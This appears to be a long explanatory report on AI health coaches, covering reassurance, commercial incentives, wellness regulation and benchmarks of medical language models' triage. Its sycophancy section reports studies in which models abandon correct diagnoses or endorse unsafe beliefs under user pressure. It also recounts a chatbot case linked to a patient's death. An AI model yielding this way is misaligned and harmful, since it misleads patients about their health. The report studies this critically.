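> You don't need an ultrasound for this nodule now. Keep the report and mention it at your next routine visit. The nodule is 8 mm. For someone your age with no warning signs on the scan, US radiologists recommend an ultrasound only if the nodule is 15 mm or larger. It could still be a small cancer. Many small thyroid cancers never cause trouble, but doctors can't tell which ones, so looking further could lead to an operation you don't need. This advice rests on observational studies and expert agreement, not on randomised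 trials. See a doctor sooner if you can feel a lump, have trouble swallowing or are hoarse for more than a few weeks. I've seen only the written report. If it recommends an ultrasound, ask the radiologist why.

In the poor version, the coach promises something it can't know and then takes it back. "Peace of mind" is also a weak reason for a scan that can lead to a biopsy. In the better version, the coach admits that the nodule could be cancer and explains why she can still leave it alone, which should make the advice easier to trust if she later reads about thyroid cancer online.

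### "Just give me a grade"

A user who asks for a grade usually wants to know whether to worry, and that is a reasonable question. The coach can answer it without inventing a score. If user A asked for a grade for his heart, it could reply:

> I can't give you a fair grade, because nobody has shown what such a grade would predict. One of the 20 results in your report needs repeating, and none of them is a reason to see a doctor this week. If you tell me your blood pressure and whether you smoke, I can use a standard calculator to estimate your chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years.

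This sorts his results by what he should do about them, which is easier to act on than a grade of C. Unlike a letter grade, the calculator's estimate has a defined meaning that researchers can check against what happens to people. If he insists, the answer should stay the same, unlike the grades ChatGPT gave Geoffrey Fowler.

### Repeated requests for reassurance

User C may ask the next day whether the coach is sure, and again the day after. The coach should answer her first question fully. Some worry is normal. In a survey that Xanthos cites, about half of the respondents with a lung nodule reported at least mild distress, and distress was worse among those whose clinicians hadn't told them promptly. Only about 6% of the patients in the study responded.

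Clearer wording may not calm her. In an online experiment with 803 people, an AI-simplified report of a brain scan raised comprehension slightly, from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7, but didn't clearly reduce anxiety. An ultrasound done for reassurance might well not calm her either. A review of 14 trials with 3,828 patients at low risk of serious disease found that diagnostic tests had no clear overall effect on their worry about illness.

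When she asks again, the coach should first find out whether anything has changed, because a new lump or a hoarse voice would need a new answer. If nothing has, it should repeat its conclusion at the same strength. Moving from "you don't need an ultrasound now" to "you're definitely fine" would be untrue, and it would teach her that asking again gets a better answer. By the fourth or fifth time, it could say:

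> Nothing you've told me changes yesterday's advice. You don't need an ultrasound now, and I still can't promise that the nodule is harmless. Asking me again won't make either of us more certain. Can you feel a lump, or has your voice or swallowing changed? If not, you can leave this until your next routine visit. If the worry is affecting your sleep or work, I suggest seeing a doctor about that, because there are good treatments for it.

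Cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change how they respond to worrying thoughts, has reduced health anxiety in randomised trials. Referring C for treatment of her worry could therefore help her more than explaining her nodule again.

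## Keeping engagement and sales out of the advice

The best outcome for user C is that she stops thinking about her nodule until her next routine visit. That may not be best for the company behind her coach, because a subscriber who stops opening the app may cancel, while a worried one may buy another test. These incentives don't prove that any coach gives worse advice, so evidence that companies have them should be considered separately from evidence that the incentives affect what users read.

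### How a business goal reaches the screen

| Business goal | What the user sees | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that it skews a coach's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people subscribed | Daily scores, plans and insights | Direct | Absent |
| Bring people back to the app | Unprompted alerts and nudges | Indirect: coaches send them, but the motive isn't public | Absent |
| Sell tests and supplements | Offers from the company that interprets the results | Direct | Indirect |
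| Earn referral fees | Links to partners | Absent | Absent |
| Sell advertising | Adverts beside a conversation | Direct for ChatGPT in general, absent for health chats | Absent |
| Win users' approval | Answers that agree with them | Direct | Direct for language models, absent for complete coaches |

Several coaches depend on subscriptions. Google's, for example, was released first to Fitbit Premium members (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026, *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*). One advantage of subscriptions is that they reduce a company's need for advertisers. But Jialin Liu and Siru Liu (2026) warn in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that paid tiers can leave the people with the greatest health needs with the weakest tools. No published evidence shows that any of these companies charges extra for more alerts.

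Sales incentives are easier to see. Oura sells both blood panels and the software that explains them. Viome, a microbiome-testing company, has sold supplements matched to its own tests. Function Health sells both lab tests and whole-body MRI, so a flagged result from one can create demand for the other. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can read Function's results, but whether either company earns anything from such a purchase isn't documented.

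When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said adverts would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. That promise limits only where adverts appear. Liu and Liu point out that companies outside regulated health care can also reuse conversations for advertising or profiling. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally covers only health providers, insurers and their contractors, so many conversations with a coach fall outside it. Their paper is an argument about risks and doesn't show that any coach described here uses health chats this way.

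### What people with something to sell leave out

The best evidence on sales and overdiagnosis comes from social media. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests that companies promote to healthy people. The accounts had a combined 194 million followers. Of the posts, 87.1% mentioned a benefit, 14.7% a harm and 6.1% overdiagnosis or overuse. Only 6.4% cited scientific evidence.

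| Test | Mentioned a harm | Mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse | Urged viewers to get tested | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-body MRI | 20.0% | 17.4% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Multi-cancer blood test | 30.5% | 2.5% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| AMH, a hormone test sold as a fertility check | 11.7% | 3.6% | 37.8% | 84.2% |
| Gut microbiome | 6.6% | 6.1% | 54.8% | 87.8% |
| Testosterone | 4.6% | 1.0% | 73.1% | 72.6% |
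| All five | 14.7% | 6.1% | 50.7% | 68.0% |

A financial interest could mean selling the test, having a sponsor, offering a discount code or receiving a free test. Posts from accounts with such an interest had 76% lower odds of mentioning a harm. Combined with the published totals, this implies that about 8% of those posts mentioned a harm, compared with about 28% of the others. Doctors' posts were much more likely to mention harms. Of the 60 posts about multi-cancer tests that mentioned a harm, 39 played it down.

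The study can't show that financial interests led influencers to leave out harms, since enthusiasts may be more likely both to become sellers and to overlook harms. Influencers also aren't coaches, but a coach whose owner sells blood panels has the same reason to omit harms, and comparing its answer with a rival's is harder for users than scrolling to another post. Topol (2026) describes testing, technology and supplement companies selling "health anxiety to healthy people" in *Deborah Cohen*, notes from a conversation with the journalist of that name. That is an opinion, but the figures from Nickel and colleagues are consistent with it.

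### Models that learn to please

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Training can produce it unintentionally. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, the language model learns to agree. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that preference models reward sycophancy, and another which found that models trained to be warmer validate more false beliefs.

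In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested how a patient's insistence affects AI models' diagnoses. Nine models each read 1,391 cases written in the patient's voice and listed their five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a particular diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative.

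The two models closest to what consumers use did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When patients proposed a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude never accepted it, Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model, accepted it half the time. Patients who said they had a rare disease and that doctors had always dismissed them were the most persuasive across the models, persuading them 43.0% of the time.

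A patient who disagreed without proposing a diagnosis also got the models to change their leading diagnosis, and did so more often than most patients who did propose one. User C keeps asking whether her coach is sure, and that may be enough to change its answer even though her question contains no new information.

Some of those changes may have been harmless or even useful, because many of the cases were so hard that a model's first diagnosis was often wrong. The 23.2% figure is therefore more informative than the 42.7% of conversations in which the leading diagnosis changed at all.

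An eager-to-please coach moves towards whatever the user wants, which can be less care as well as more. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a user defends an unsafe belief with increasing pressure over five turns. The table gives the share of answers that supported the unsafe belief, averaged over all the models and four versions of their instructions.

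| Turn | What the user relies on | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet, only the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | A demand that the model agree | 75.7% |

At turn 3, 46.3% of the answers were noncommittal, so the drop there isn't a recovery. Models gave way most readily when users played down symptoms and resisted seeking care. If a user with chest pain insisted that it was only indigestion, a coach that first told him to call an ambulance might end up agreeing with him.

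Many of the 20 models were small or old, and the scripted user pressed on regardless of what the model replied. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its answers, but half of its conversations still included at least one such answer. Adding a few sentences that directly told the models not to be sycophantic lowered the overall rate of unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%, which is useful but not nearly enough.

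Users often lead a chatbot towards the answer they want. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real users' health conversations with chatbots, about 23% of the messages asking about treatment contained a leading question that can invite sycophancy.

Sycophancy can contribute to serious harm. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. A chatbot reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment even after two doctors whose study it had misdescribed told him the chatbot was wrong. He relented too late and died of his cancer. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to judge a coach on more than its first answer.

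### Worry caused by tracking

Frequent tracking can be harmful even when every message is polite and accurate. In Timmerman Report's *Wellness Tech* (2026), David Shaywitz describes orthosomnia, in which people sleep badly because they are preoccupied with their sleep data. He also mentions "Oura paranoia", an obsession with a wearable's numbers. One user described constantly trying to "make the ring happy".

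These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The term orthosomnia comes from a 2017 report on three patients. Anxious people may also be more likely to buy trackers in the first place.

Experiments give better evidence that a discouraging number can do harm. Shaywitz describes a 2023 study in which people wore an Apple Watch and walked about 7,000 steps a day. One group saw a count 40% too low, or about 4,200 steps. After four weeks, they felt worse, ate worse and had higher blood pressure and heart rates than people who saw their true count. A third group saw a count 40% too high and did no better than those who saw their true count. In a 2018 experiment, people with insomnia received invented feedback from a sleep tracker. Those told they had slept badly were less alert and in a less positive mood that day than those told they had slept well.

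An inaccurate score can do harm even before anyone orders a test. A coach that repeats a watch's low VO2 max estimate without a caveat may discourage someone who is fitter than the estimate suggests. Nobody has tested whether such an error has the same effect as understating a step count by 40%.

Tracking can also reassure people. Shaywitz cites an analysis by the US health company CVS and its insurer Aetna, in which medical spending was about $10 a month lower for members of a programme that combined a wearable with incentives than for similar members outside it. Participants also made fewer specialist visits and fewer emergency visits for minor problems. This suggests that wearables don't always create demand for care. But people chose whether to enrol, and some of the savings came from fewer mental-health visits, which could be good or bad.

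### When engagement helps

Changing diet and exercise takes months, so an app that people open often may do them good. The strongest evidence comes from *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025), in which Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues randomly referred 368 overweight US adults with prediabetes (raised blood sugar that isn't yet diabetes) to an automated app or to a programme led by human coaches. The National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

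To succeed, participants had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5% for a year and also do one of three things:

- lose at least 5% of their weight
- lose at least 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

The success rate was 31.7% in the app group and 31.9% in the human-led group. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out its success rate being more than 15 percentage points lower. They ruled out a gap larger than 8.2 points. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that more people started the automated programme than the human-led one (93.4% against 82.7%) and more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%).

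The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded on their own. An older automated programme, Alive-PD, beat usual care in a randomised trial. Over six months, average HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and 0.18 without it, according to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*. People in the programme also lost more weight. These results support automated coaching for people with a known risk and a clear goal, but they provide little evidence about healthy people who ask a language model to interpret 50 blood markers.

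They also don't show that using an app more is better. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, looked at 151 people from the trial's app group. Those who opened the app on more than 175 days had 2.6 times the odds of success of those who opened it on 49 days or fewer. But motivated people may both use an app more and lose more weight, and early success may keep people coming back. Lalani and colleagues therefore warn against treating the link as causal.

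Their survey gives companies that rely on alerts reason to doubt how much alerts help users. The app's push notifications used reinforcement learning, which adjusts future prompts based on how users respond to earlier ones. Only 29% of the 128 respondents agreed that the notifications had helped them reach their goals, while 50% said so of the digital scale. Weight and activity tracking also scored higher than notifications. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that patients still valued human contact, which the app couldn't offer.

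App use fell during the year. Lalani and colleagues suggest that some people may have lost interest, while others had learned what they needed. A company that counts days of use would record both groups as losses.

### What a wellness label allows

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. Under its guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), which took effect on 6 January, a product qualifies only if it is meant solely for general wellness and poses little risk. It can't pierce the skin, for example. The guidance's examples of acceptable claims include improving the flow of "qi" energy. The FDA states that qualifying doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

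A product can mention a disease if it is widely accepted that a healthy lifestyle helps with it. For example, an app may claim to promote exercise, which "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". The evidence that exercise lowers blood pressure is excellent, but the company doesn't have to show that its app gets anyone to exercise.

The guidance also covers sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood sugar or oxygen through the skin. If such an estimate looks like a number doctors use, the company must have validated its accuracy, through its own testing or published research, but doesn't have to show clinical utility.

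A health product can present a confident insight alongside a disclaimer. One example, from *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* (Boxall, 2026), is Google's Blood Pressure Trends, a monthly report that may warn users of high blood pressure. Google says that research backs the feature, but describes it in the small print as "for general wellness and informational purposes only". When Boxall showed data from several wearables to doctors, nurses and paramedics, they dismissed it as unreliable. The data had prompted him to make an appointment, and medical tests found nothing wrong. This is only one anecdote, but it plausibly shows how a product with no duty to prove a benefit can still lead people to have tests.

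The wellness label may also make messages vaguer. A wellness product can suggest seeing a health professional, but only if the notification doesn't name a disease, call the result abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment. The recommended message to user A breaks these conditions, for example by giving the TSH level at which doctors start to consider treatment. A company that wants to keep the label is safer telling him that "a professional evaluation may be helpful". That is the default message that leaves people unsure what to do.

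Wellness researchers can avoid questions about harm in a similar way. Green and colleagues discuss the P100 study, in which 108 people without symptoms received intensive testing and lifestyle coaching. Every participant was labeled with a risk factor such as prediabetes. The researchers reported improvements but had no control group. When critics raised the risk of overdiagnosis, the researchers questioned whether harms were relevant, saying the study was about "scientific wellness" and not medical diagnosis.

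### Rules for coaches that go further

FDA policy treats some watch features as medical devices rather than wellness products. Software that analyses an ECG is one example, and Apple needed the agency's authorisation for its irregular-pulse alert in 2018. But authorisation of user B's alert doesn't cover what a separate chatbot tells him about it.

US law also exempts some software that helps with medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals and lets them check the basis for its recommendations, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for patients can't use this exemption and stays under the FDA's other policies. One reason for the checking requirement is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. FDA officials explained in an industry town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026),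 that this bias grows when a decision is urgent. The reasoning applies at least as strongly to consumers, because a frightened user late at night knows less than a doctor and may have no one to ask.

A coach that explains user A's TSH names a disease, so it isn't plainly a wellness product, and it serves a patient, so it can't use the exemption for professionals. Its classification depends heavily on what the company says the product is for, which is probably one reason OpenAI says its health feature isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

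The FDA issued both guidances without asking for public comment. Its commissioner said they would promote innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither specifically mentions AI. The day after issuing them, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Companies have good reason to welcome clearer boundaries and lower costs, and some useful products will reach people sooner. But the changes weaken the commercial reason to run a trial, because a company can sell a wellness product without one.

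The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. It usually covers software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions, which generally falls into class IIa or higher. The manufacturer then needs a clinical evaluation and approval from an independent body. Authorities consider promotional material when they determine a product's purpose, so a small-print disclaimer may not exempt a product advertised for early detection of disease.

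Consumer protection law covers wellness products too. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive health claims and expects companies to have scientific evidence for the health claims they make. In 2023 it penalised GoodRx, a prescription discount service, for sharing users' health information with advertising companies despite promising not to. EU law bans misleading commercial practices, and authorities can require a trader to prove its factual claims. These laws work best against specific promises, because a false claim such as "prevents strokes" is much easier to disprove than a vague one such as "your recovery needs attention today".

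### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers could start before regulators act, by replacing time in the app as a measure of success. For user A, success would mean that he repeats his test on time, understands the result and stops checking if it is normal. Measuring this takes months and requires information that users may not want to share. A company could also game the measure by reassuring everyone, so the measure would have to count missed disease as well as needless follow-up.

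A *limit on alerts* would prevent many false alarms. Suppose a coach takes ten measurements a day and sends an alert whenever one is in the worst 2.5% of the user's own readings. A person whose health never changes would still get about 91 alerts a year (10 × 0.025 × 365). The coach could put these readings into a monthly summary instead, but it would then sometimes report a real change several weeks late. Danger signs and authorised alerts such as user B's should therefore bypass the limit.

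The most important commercial safeguard is to keep sales away from abnormal results, because that is when people are most worried. User A needs two thyroid tests. If his coach offers him a 50-marker panel instead, he could easily get an answer to one question and end up with two new ones. Banning all links to labs would be inconvenient, especially for people without a doctor, so a reasonable compromise is for the coach to name the exact tests he needs and list several places that offer them, including any free or insured option. The coach's owner would not be paid for his choice.

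The coach should also *disclose financial interests* alongside its advice, for example: "Our company sells this test. You can also get it through your doctor or another lab." Disclosure is easy, but it is a weak safeguard. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Disclosure should therefore supplement the separation of sales from advice, not replace it.

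To limit sycophancy, a coach can record its recommendation and reasons, then change the recommendation only if the user supplies a new fact or points out a mistake, not because the user is displeased. The coach may then stick to a wrong recommendation when a user is right but struggles to explain why. Developers should also be wary of training on ratings given straight after an answer, because a user may give "you're definitely fine" five stars and regret it a year later.

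People also need an easy way to stop tracking a metric. Someone who lies awake worrying about a sleep score should be able to hide it in a tap or two, without deleting the app or losing other data. The coach could suggest hiding a number when a user keeps checking it but it doesn't affect any decision. Some people will want to turn off something useful. For example, a stroke survivor might silence irregular-pulse alerts. The coach should then explain once what the person would miss, and do as they ask.

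## What tests of medical language models have found

A coach that resists pressure from its user can still start with the wrong advice. Researchers disagree about whether language models more often send people to doctors needlessly or leave out tests or treatment they need. Most models make both mistakes. Which one does more harm depends largely on how many of the people asking are ill, and most test cases describe people in worse health than users A, B and C.

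### ChatGPT's health feature on 60 invented cases

The best-known test examined a consumer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January, within days of its launch, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care.

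Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a study in which researchers wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 specialties. Three doctors set the right level of urgency for each scenario, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then presented each scenario in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions changed the patient's race or gender, added someone who played down the symptoms, or gave the patient a practical problem such as having no insurance or transport.

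ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well. It did badly on less obvious ones, mainly a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. When a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

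The 51.6% figure is less precise than it looks because the 960 responses came from only 60 scenarios. It depends heavily on a few emergencies, each given to ChatGPT 16 times, and doesn't mean that ChatGPT misses half of all emergencies.

The over-triage was also milder than it might seem from the 64.8% figure. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT sent no patients without an emergency to the emergency room. When it erred with people who only needed rest, it usually suggested something like booking a doctor's appointment, which is again the "consult your doctor" default.

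### Did the exam format cause the failures?

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that OpenAI built the feature for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, rather than for a verdict on a single message. The spokesperson added that few people had access yet and that OpenAI was still working on safety before a wider release. That release came in July, so the January results may no longer describe the product.

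The objection has some merit, because the researchers' prompt told ChatGPT to use only the information in the message, to answer with one of four letters, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested the effect of such rules in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They gave five models 17 scenarios, once under exam-style rules and once as messages a patient might type.

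Accuracy rose from 63.6% under the exam rules to 70.1% with the natural messages. The difference was far larger when the researchers changed only the form of the answer in one asthma case.

| Model | Advised emergency care when choosing a letter | Advised it in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
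| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A multiple-choice format can therefore make a model look dangerous when its ordinary answer would have been right. But the format doesn't explain every failure. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's own prompts, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 of the ketoacidosis case. Removing the exam rules from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. Even with natural messages, the five models got about 30% of the triage decisions wrong.

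The critics also couldn't test ChatGPT's health feature, because it wasn't available in Australia. They used language models to write their scenarios and judge the free-text answers. They accept that real-world performance may be no better than the original study found. So 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use, and nobody has published a good one.

### Models often advise before they ask

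OpenAI's defence relies on follow-up questions, but models often don't ask them. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 123 cases, with 269 stages in all. Each case had up to three stages, and the patient revealed more at each one. The right response at each stage was either to ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend a routine visit, or recommend urgent care.

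The researchers ran the test twice, first giving the models only the patient's words, then adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended a routine visit instead.

When someone wrote that they felt dizzy and asked what to do, ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and went through the common causes before asking questions such as whether the room was spinning. The questions were sensible, but a dizzy person might not have read that far. User B's coach could also ask too late, and his next step depends on whether he has fainted or has chest pain.

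The next table shows results for four of the 11 models, first without the instruction and then with it. "Missed care" means the model didn't recommend a professional when the patient needed one. "Unnecessary care" means it recommended one when it should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

| Model | Missed care | Unnecessary care | Missed urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 5.5% | 43.1% → 56.9% | 15.7% → 9.8% |
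| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% → 4.8% | 34.1% → 48.0% | 19.6% → 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% → 17.8% | 61.8% → 35.0% | 15.7% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% → 63.7% | 6.5% → 14.6% | 45.1% → 37.3% |

Adding a few words to the prompt cut the share of patients needing care whom GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed from about one in four to about one in 20, but both models also recommended more unnecessary care. The same words had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. A model therefore has no fixed tendency to recommend too much or too little care. A developer's instructions to a coach may matter as much as the choice of model, so a result for GPT-5.5 may not apply to a coach built on it.

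The figures for unnecessary care overstate the problem somewhat. In 74 of the 123 stages that could count towards them, the model should have asked a question, and the answer might have shown that the patient did need a doctor. The other 49 stages, where self-care was right, are more relevant to healthy users. On average, the models suggested self-care in 54.7% of those stages without the instruction and 45.3% with it.

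Some of the errors arose because the models had to respond before they had all the information. On the half of the cases that the researchers analysed this way, the models with the instruction chose the right response in 58.4% of all stages but in 73.9% of final stages, when the patient had revealed everything. A coach connected to medical records starts with more information than these models did, but records don't show whether user B feels faint right now.

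GPT-5.5 helped to build the cases and classified every answer, so its judgement affects both the cases and the scores. A public health doctoral student and a medical trainee checked the cases that needed human review. In a check of 120 answers, one reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's classification 95% of the time and the other 85%. Several models scored higher than GPT-5.5, so it didn't obviously favour itself. The benchmark also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have affected 9% of them. Wordy models could have lost points for leaving out advice they hadn't reached yet.

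### More care than doctors recommend

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors, which Hua and colleagues did not do. The cases were questions people had put to doctors on an online forum, descriptions of invented cancer patients, and teaching and exam cases. For each case, doctors and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test, scan or referral. Three doctors from a panel of ten read each original case, and the majority view counted as correct.

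Most of the five models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. The best model, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority on 91.7% of decisions, slightly more than the doctors' 90.5%. A model can therefore match doctors on overall accuracy and still err towards more care.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the cases in ways meant to preserve the medical facts. Some rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound more emotional and colloquial, or more hesitant and anxious. These changes often increased the amount of unnecessary care. The emotional wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

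A rewrite can accidentally change the facts, for example by making a pain sound worse, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. The table shows the average change in accuracy across all the rewrites.

| Who decided | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
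| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

If user C describes her nodule calmly one day and in a panic the next, a model sensitive to tone might suggest an ultrasound only on the second day.

All five models are much older or smaller than those behind today's coaches, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date. The comparison may also favor the doctors, because their own votes determined which answers counted as correct. But an earlier study of real hospital records, published in 2024 by Williams, Miao and colleagues, found the same tendency. It reported that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recommended admission, X-rays and antibiotics too readily for emergency patients, and were less accurate overall than a junior doctor.

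### What models leave out

NOHARM, a benchmark from a team led by Stanford and Harvard researchers, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based the benchmark's 100 cases on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect patients. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug. Her doctor asks whether she can have the next dose.

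For each case, the team listed actions that a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total. A panel of 29 doctors rated them from 1 to 9, with three doctors rating each action. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. An error counts as severe only if all three raters gave the action the most extreme score. For the woman with melanoma, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead cautiously with the drug, while GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose.

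The first version, published in December 2025, tested 31 models. The worst could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of the severe errors were omissions. That version gave each model three main scores:

- *Safety* measured how well the model avoided harm of either kind.
- *Completeness* measured how many of the needed actions it included.
- *Restraint* measured how well it left out actions of doubtful value.

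Safety was highest in models with moderate Restraint. A model that lists every possible test will include some harmful ones, but very restrained models leave out some that the patient needs, and most severe errors were omissions.

The 2026 version added ten variants of each case and four search-based tools built for doctors. It also replaced the three scores with precision (the share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate), recall (the share of needed actions that the model included) and a combination of the two called F1. The main result did not change. Responses had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. Nearly every model did worse on recall than on precision.

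| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| Recommending nothing at all | 37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| LiSA, AMBOSS's tool for doctors | 2.9% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Llama come from Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, and the figure for LiSA comes from its maker, AMBOSS. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, reports that Doximity's tool beat two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the same test, but doesn't give their scores. AMBOSS and Doximity are promoting their own products, though Wu's team also found that the tools built for doctors did better as a group.

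The benchmark can't support Klaus and MacCarthy's conclusion that almost one in ten of GPT-5.5's answers about health could cause severe harm. Its cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and most questions to a chatbot are easier. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as real-world rates. Their automatic grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted but a patient might not, so some of them could matter more in a health coach's answers.

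*IatroBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it scored. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, and Claude Opus averaged 0.79 and 0.16. Claude Opus's omission score was the lowest of the six, but it warrants some caution because Claude Opus was also the judge.

### Why needless tests barely affect the score

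NOHARM gives far more weight to dangerous errors than to wasteful ones. Mild, moderate and severe errors count 1, 8 and 24 points. An action rated 4 to 6, which the raters considered neither clearly helpful nor clearly harmful, counts a third of a point. Suppose a patient needs two actions, and omitting the first could cause severe harm while omitting the second could cause moderate harm. Model X recommends both and adds six tests of doubtful value. Model Y recommends only the second action.

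$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32 ÷ (32 + 2) = 94% | 8 ÷ 8 = 100% |
| Recall | 32 ÷ 32 = 100% | 8 ÷ 32 = 25% |
| F1 | 97% | 40% |

Model X deserves the higher score here because it recommended the most important action, but its six extra tests lowered its score by only three percentage points. In a healthy person, there might be no vital action to miss, and six extra tests could produce a false positive and start a cascade of further tests and treatment.

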